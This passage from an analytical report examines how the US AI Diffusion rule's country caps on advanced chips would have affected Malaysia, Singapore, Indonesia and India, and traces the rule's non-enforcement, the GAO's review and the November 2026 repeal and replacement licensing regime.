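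On CSIS's more cautious figure, Malaysia would have had about 1.7 gigawatts of power for AI, enough to run 68 times as many GB300s as the standard cap allowed. Buyers without validated status would have exceeded that cap if they had owned more than 1.5% of those chips.

The Malaysian conglomerate YTL could have done that alone. It had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and offer AI cloud services. If YTL had spent half of that money on GB300s, it would have filled two caps. With national validated status, it could have held more than five caps' worth of chips by the end of 2026, which would have let it spend the entire $4.3 billion on GB300s.

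Most of the other capacity was for foreign companies, and the country cap was not the main obstacle for them.

### Oracle and the 7% limit

Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia threatened to breach the company's own 7% limit, not the country cap. Patel and colleagues found that Oracle's plans were "way over" that limit. Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck attacked the new policy in three blog posts between December 2024 and February 2025, and CSIS attributed his criticism to the company's exposure in Malaysia.

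By a rough calculation, if Oracle spent half of the $6.5 billion on GB300s, it would have about 162,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia. To stay within the rule's 7% limit for a single country, it would then have needed 2.3 million worldwide, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Other American companies could not easily have taken over Oracle's sites. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it to its limit. CSIS expected much of the displaced business to go to Australia, a Tier 1 country with about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, where the leading landlords already built mainly for large cloud companies. The move would have suited Oracle better than YTL, which would have needed validated status to install large numbers of chips in Australia too.

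Like the French company in the earlier example, Oracle might instead have applied for ordinary licences, and its chips would then probably have counted against Malaysia's cap. Half of Oracle's planned spending would have bought enough chips to fill the cap three times over, leaving Malaysian companies with only the exempt routes.

### Chinese tenants

CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. DayOne, a data-center company formerly called GDS, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026 and had leased much of it to ByteDance, so the two figures overlap. ByteDance's leases alone could have held 25 caps of GB300s, but the effect of the cap would have depended on who owned the chips:

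- **ByteDance.** The existing controls on Chinese companies would have stopped it first, however much room Malaysia had under its cap.
- **A Malaysian cloud company without validated status.** It would have needed ordinary licences for chips that it rented to ByteDance, and those chips would have counted. The cap would have allowed it to fill at most 25 of the 628 megawatts.
- **An American cloud company with universal status.** The country cap would not have applied. The company could have let ByteDance run models on its chips, but not train the most advanced ones.

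The cap would therefore have restricted Chinese use most where a local company acted as the intermediary.

Even without ByteDance's 628 megawatts, Malaysia would have had almost 1.1 gigawatts of AI capacity. If validated American companies owned 90% of it, the remaining 107 megawatts could have held more than four times as many GB300s as the country cap allowed. YTL's allowance as a validated company could have covered that many chips by 2027, but several smaller cloud companies would have had to compete for chips under the country cap. Malaysia would very likely have reached its cap, and sooner than India.

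But abolishing the cap would have helped India more. Indian companies and the Indian government wanted their own chips and could have bought more under a higher cap. In Malaysia, a higher cap would have helped YTL and its local competitors, but Oracle would still have been limited to its 7%, and ByteDance would still have faced the controls on China. CSIS was right that Malaysia had the most capacity at risk, but it was describing the effect of the whole rule, not just the cap.

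### Malaysia by late 2026

Investors continued to put money into Malaysian data centers after Washington dropped the rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) for data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. If buyers without validated status had spent a tenth of that sum on GB300s, they would have filled about three caps in nine months. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government had approved 117 data-center projects by November.

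Investment and approvals in Malaysia are weaker evidence than India's chip imports, because the money also pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers, and some projects may never open. But the investment and approvals show that demand for sites in Malaysia was still strong almost two years after CSIS made its forecast.

Chinese demand has remained part of the boom. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported in November 2026 that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, Malaysia. The case would have been hard to classify under the Diffusion rule. If Speedmatrix owned the chips and had no validated status, they would have counted against Malaysia's cap, even though the user was in China and YTL owned the building.

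Some of the demand may not have been for data centers in Malaysia. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, that would buy about 102,000 chips, roughly twice Malaysia's cap. The true number may be much lower, since the records also cover ordinary servers. Under the rule, smugglers using ordinary licences could not have taken 102,000 chips through Malaysia, but they could have used up the cap before honest buyers applied.

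The recent slowdown suggests how lenders might have reacted to the caps. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites executives who said that by 13 November 2026, with new American controls expected, banks had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia. A few days later, the United States announced a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries (The Star, *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia*, 2026). The banks' reaction supports CSIS's warning about landlords who had borrowed heavily, although a published cap would at least have made clear how many chips the country could expect.

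### Singapore and re-exported chips

Singapore had less space and electricity for data centers than its neighbors. In 2019 it stopped approving new ones, after projections that data centers could use 12% of the country's electricity by 2030. It later allowed 80 megawatts for four new sites and in 2024 promised another 300 megawatts, with priority for green energy. CSIS expected most other growth to come from replacing or improving old buildings.

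These limits might not have kept Singapore under its cap, which a single 25-megawatt data center could have filled. But American cloud companies would probably have taken much of the new capacity, and their chips would not have counted toward it. Goujon and colleagues named the Singaporean telecom company Singtel, another likely buyer, as a possible national validated end user, a status that would have exempted it. Singapore could plausibly have stayed under the cap until the end of 2027 if Singtel had been approved, but otherwise one large Singtel order might have filled it.

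Singapore is also a major trading hub, and Patel and colleagues read its Tier 2 status as a sign that Washington believed smugglers were sending many chips through it to China. The way chips travelled through the country would have determined whether they counted against its cap.

If a company in Singapore ordered chips for delivery to Johor, BIS would have counted them against Malaysia's cap. A private distributor could probably have stored chips in a Singapore warehouse under the manufacturing exception, and a later licensed sale to a company in Indonesia would have counted against Indonesia's cap. If a Singaporean data center lawfully moved its chips abroad, they should have come off Singapore's total, provided BIS learned of the move.

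Smuggled chips would have been the main problem. A smuggler who obtained a licence for Singapore and sent the chips to China would not have told BIS, so the chips would still have counted against Singapore's cap, leaving less room for honest buyers.

Shah describes a case in which an Indian company reportedly imported 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and sold them to Russia for $300 million. That is about $273,000 each, close to the price of an H100 server, so the 1,100 items were probably eight-chip servers. In that case, the company would have exported 8,800 H100s, nearly 18% of a country cap. If BIS had licensed the shipment to India under the Diffusion rule, other Indian buyers would have lost that share of the cap until someone discovered the diversion.

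### Indonesia

Indonesia had more land and energy than Singapore, but fewer AI projects than Malaysia. CSIS highlighted a campus in Jatiluhur that could grow to 500 megawatts, where the data-center company BDx had finished the first phase. The campus runs on renewable power and can supply up to 120 kilowatts to each liquid-cooled rack, close to what a rack of GB200s needs.

At full size, the campus could have held so many GB300s that a tenant without validated status would have filled Indonesia's cap by using 5% of the campus's capacity. But planned capacity is weak evidence of demand, and CSIS named no tenant planning to buy that many chips. The Chinese company Tencent had promised $500 million for its third data center in Indonesia by 2030. This does not show that the country cap would have mattered, because the controls on China would have covered Tencent's advanced chips, as they did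 ByteDance's in Malaysia.

Indonesia's own buyers could probably have stayed under the cap through 2027 if each had bought a few thousand chips. Malaysian cloud companies were the larger risk. Once Malaysia's cap was full, they could have applied for licences to build in Indonesia, where BIS would have counted the chips against Indonesia's cap. Two or three such companies could have filled it, even if Indonesian demand had grown slowly.

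## How the caps ended and what replaced them

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule, but the country caps stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The rule that removed them sets no national totals. It requires licences for chips going to certain countries, and for chips in data centers anywhere that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

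### The announcement of May 2025

The department argued that the Diffusion rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged US relations with them. This second objection applied directly to the caps, since only Tier 2 countries had them. The department did not discuss whether the cap of 790 million TPP was too low. It promised a replacement rule but gave no date.

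On the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked violating US export controls, with penalties that could include imprisonment. Buyers in Tier 2 countries no longer faced a cap on American chips and had a new reason to avoid Chinese chips, the main alternative.

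Most buyers in Tier 2 countries, including those in India, Malaysia and Brazil, could go on importing chips without a licence. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed one. BIS ignored the cap when it approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, although the regulations still called for it to refuse orders that large.

### Eighteen months on the books

A promise not to enforce a rule is weaker than a repeal, because officials can withdraw it with another announcement. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not removed the Diffusion rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The Trump administration was unlikely to revive the caps, but a company planning a multiyear data center project in Brazil had no legal assurance that the caps were gone.

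Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to strike it down.

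In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, issued on 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the department's announced repeal of the diffusion rule was not yet open to review because the department had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. GAO also concluded that the announced decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, and that the department should have sent it to Congress.

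The department had argued that it was only starting a longer process and telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that the instruction to officials was definitive, with no draft or comment period that might have changed it. GAO also said the instruction reached beyond the department because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for companies. In January 2026, GAO had reached a similar conclusion about a press statement in which the credit union regulator dropped a requirement to report income from overdraft fees.

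GAO also found that the Diffusion rule remained legally in effect, but its decision did not bring the caps back into use, since GAO advises Congress and cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation. Pillsbury, another law firm, reported that BIS had not submitted the announcement to Congress or indicated whether it would. Even if BIS had submitted it, a resolution by Congress to overturn the announcement and restore enforcement would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

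A second legal question affected sales more directly. For the most advanced chips, the Diffusion rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in Tier 3 countries into the same paragraph as its new worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could argue that it no longer needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* of 31 May 2026. The 2023 requirement predated the Diffusion rule, so it still applied, and the non-enforcement policy covered only chips for other buyers. The item numbers listed by Holland & Knight (2026) show that the requirement also covered computers built with the chips.

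The guidance came a year after the announcement, and by then some data centers might have installed chips for Chinese-owned companies without a licence. BIS wrote that "bona fide operators", a term it did not define, could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

### The draft that counted chips by deal

BIS had meanwhile tried to write a replacement. The White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had said it aimed to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for the use of American AI technology abroad.

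The draft's terms are known only from press reports, which described three levels of review based on purchase size. The table converts those sizes to TPP, counting each GB300 as 60,000.

| Size of purchase | Reported treatment | TPP | H100-equivalents | Standard country caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 GB300s | Light review | Up to 60 million | Up to 3,790 | Up to 0.08 |
| Between the two thresholds | Pre-authorisation | 60 million to 12 billion | 3,790 to 758,000 | 0.08 to 15 |
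| About 200,000 GB300s or more, under one owner in one country | Terms agreed between governments | 12 billion or more | 758,000 or more | 15 or more |

The lower threshold was about twice what one buyer could import in a year without review under the low-volume exception. A hospital group that wanted 3,000 H100s would have qualified for light review, and its chances of approval would not have depended on how many chips other buyers in the country had already bought. Thirteen orders of 1,000 GB300s would nearly have filled a country cap under the diffusion rule, but the draft as reported would have given a fourteenth order the same review as the first.

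The upper threshold of 200,000 GB300s, which would need about 380 megawatts, was far above anything the Diffusion rule allowed a local company. It was 2.4 times the 2027 allowance for a national validated end user. G42's approval for 35,000 chips would have fallen in the middle level, while Humain's plan to buy 600,000 would have required an agreement between governments. Governments would have had to negotiate only over a few very large deals, not over a country's total.

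BIS withdrew the rule from review after about two weeks, and the White House office announced the withdrawal on 13 March. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) gives no definite reason for it, and no official explanation has emerged. The withdrawal is not good evidence that officials had rejected size thresholds, because agencies also withdraw drafts to revise them.

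### The repeal

The next attempt came in November. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the new rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That is an unusual statement from the agency responsible for export controls. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones had "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.)

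The rule, RIN 0694-AK50, took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November 2026. Like the Diffusion rule, it is an interim final rule, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in the rule's summary that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing" the Diffusion rule. The summary does not mention the country caps separately, but BIS lists the worldwide licence requirement among the provisions it is removing. BIS could apply the caps only when it reviewed licence applications, so removing that requirement would have left most Tier 2 countries with no licences to count against their caps.

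*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives a fuller list of deletions, including the country caps, the low-volume exception, the allowances for validated data centers and the annex in which BIS would have listed countries with higher caps. None of the few surviving provisions sets a national limit.

### Licences for certain countries

The new rule restores the older licence requirements for three of BIS's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. These cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns and those under US arms embargoes. India, Poland and Switzerland aren't in any of these groups, so ordinary buyers there need no licence and face no cap.

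BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

In these five countries, chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent company there, are exempt from the requirement if the exporter reports the sales. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026. He argues that the rule explicitly favors American companies over foreign competitors in some of the fastest-growing cloud computing markets.

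In Malaysia, the 7% limit that threatened Oracle's plans no longer applies. Oracle can import unlimited chips if its suppliers report them and it does not rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. YTL, its Malaysian competitor, needs a licence, and so does a French cloud company, although the Diffusion rule treated France as a close ally.

Small Malaysian buyers are worse off than they would have been under the caps. A Malaysian university could have imported 500 H100s under the low-volume exception, but that exception is gone, so it now needs a licence unless another exception applies. A university in India can order the same chips without a licence.

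These requirements took effect three days after the public first saw them, with a 30-day exemption for qualifying shipments already on their way. BIS had given companies four months to prepare for the Diffusion rule.

### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The rule's other main control covers renting computing power, which the caps had barely affected. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing it over the internet was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

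An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The control applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

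The threshold is low compared with the other limits BIS has used:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The threshold of 758 H100s is 1.5% of a country cap, or less than three racks of GB300s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS once used to identify dangerous models. The threshold therefore restricts smaller experiments and the running of finished models for customers, as well as the largest training runs. BIS cited the running of advanced models as one of its concerns.

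Data center owners cannot avoid the control by dividing the work among connected sites. If a Malaysian company rented 200 H100s to a Chinese AI developer at each of five linked sites, the 1,000 chips would total 15.8 million TPP and need a licence. Morrison Foerster advises owners with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together.

The control also covers changes in who uses the chips after delivery. A data center owner that bought chips to serve local banks and later wanted to rent them to a Chinese company would need a licence if the total exceeded the threshold. Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

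BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show customers. This could matter a great deal in Malaysia, where ByteDance leases much of the new capacity. The exception would seem to cover choosing videos for TikTok users but not training a general AI model. Both can use the same chips, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the hardware.

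Exporters and data centers must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Selling chips to Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran them for Alibaba in Johor, would now require a licence if the amount exceeded 12 million TPP and the seller knew of Alibaba's involvement.

Foreign governments can no longer earn a higher cap by protecting the chips. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

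### Comparing the designs

The United States adopted or drafted four approaches between January 2025 and November 2026. They differ in what a buyer can know before placing an order.

| Design | What a buyer can know in advance | What officials decide | What it does about diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total (Diffusion rule) | The country's limit and how much of it is used | Who gets validated status; whether to raise a cap | Limits the chips that larger unvetted buyers can hold in each country |
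| Deal-size threshold (draft of early 2026) | Which kind of review an order will get | Whether to approve it, and on what terms | Concentrates checks on the largest purchases |
| Named recipients (UAE rule of July 2026) | Whether a company is on the list | Which companies to list | Relies on vetting a few owners |
| Licensing by destination (November 2026) | Which countries need a licence | Each application; which countries to add | Reviews most sales in countries considered risky |

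How much of the national total was left for a buyer depended on its competitors, so the published total was less predictable than it looks. For a mid-sized company, the draft's lower threshold would have been a better guide, since other buyers could not use it up. Destination licensing is very predictable for an Indian company as long as India stays off the list, but the commerce secretary can add India without setting a new number or negotiating with it first.

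A list of named recipients gives officials the most freedom, because a company not on it may have no way to know what would get it added.

Each design has a different weakness against smuggling. A country cap would have limited ordinary licences to about half of the 102,000 H100s that smugglers may have taken through Malaysia. Under the 2026 draft, smugglers could have split the computing power of all 102,000 into 27 orders, each small enough for light review, unless BIS noticed that the buyers were connected. Reviewing every sale to a non-American buyer in Malaysia is stricter than either, if BIS has the staff to do it well.

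The main weakness of destination licensing is that buyers in listed countries can get chips through unlisted ones. BIS extended licensing to the whole world in 2025 partly to stop Chinese companies from doing this, and the November rule allows that risk again for countries such as India. The control on remote access reduces the risk because it applies in every country, but it covers renting out chips, not smuggling them into China.

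The national total was also the only one of the four meant to keep unvetted buyers in friendly countries from building their own very large clusters. An Indian company can now buy enough chips to train a model of any size if it has the money and electricity. In the November rule, BIS focuses on China and other embargoed countries and no longer tries to keep the rest of the world a generation behind the frontier.
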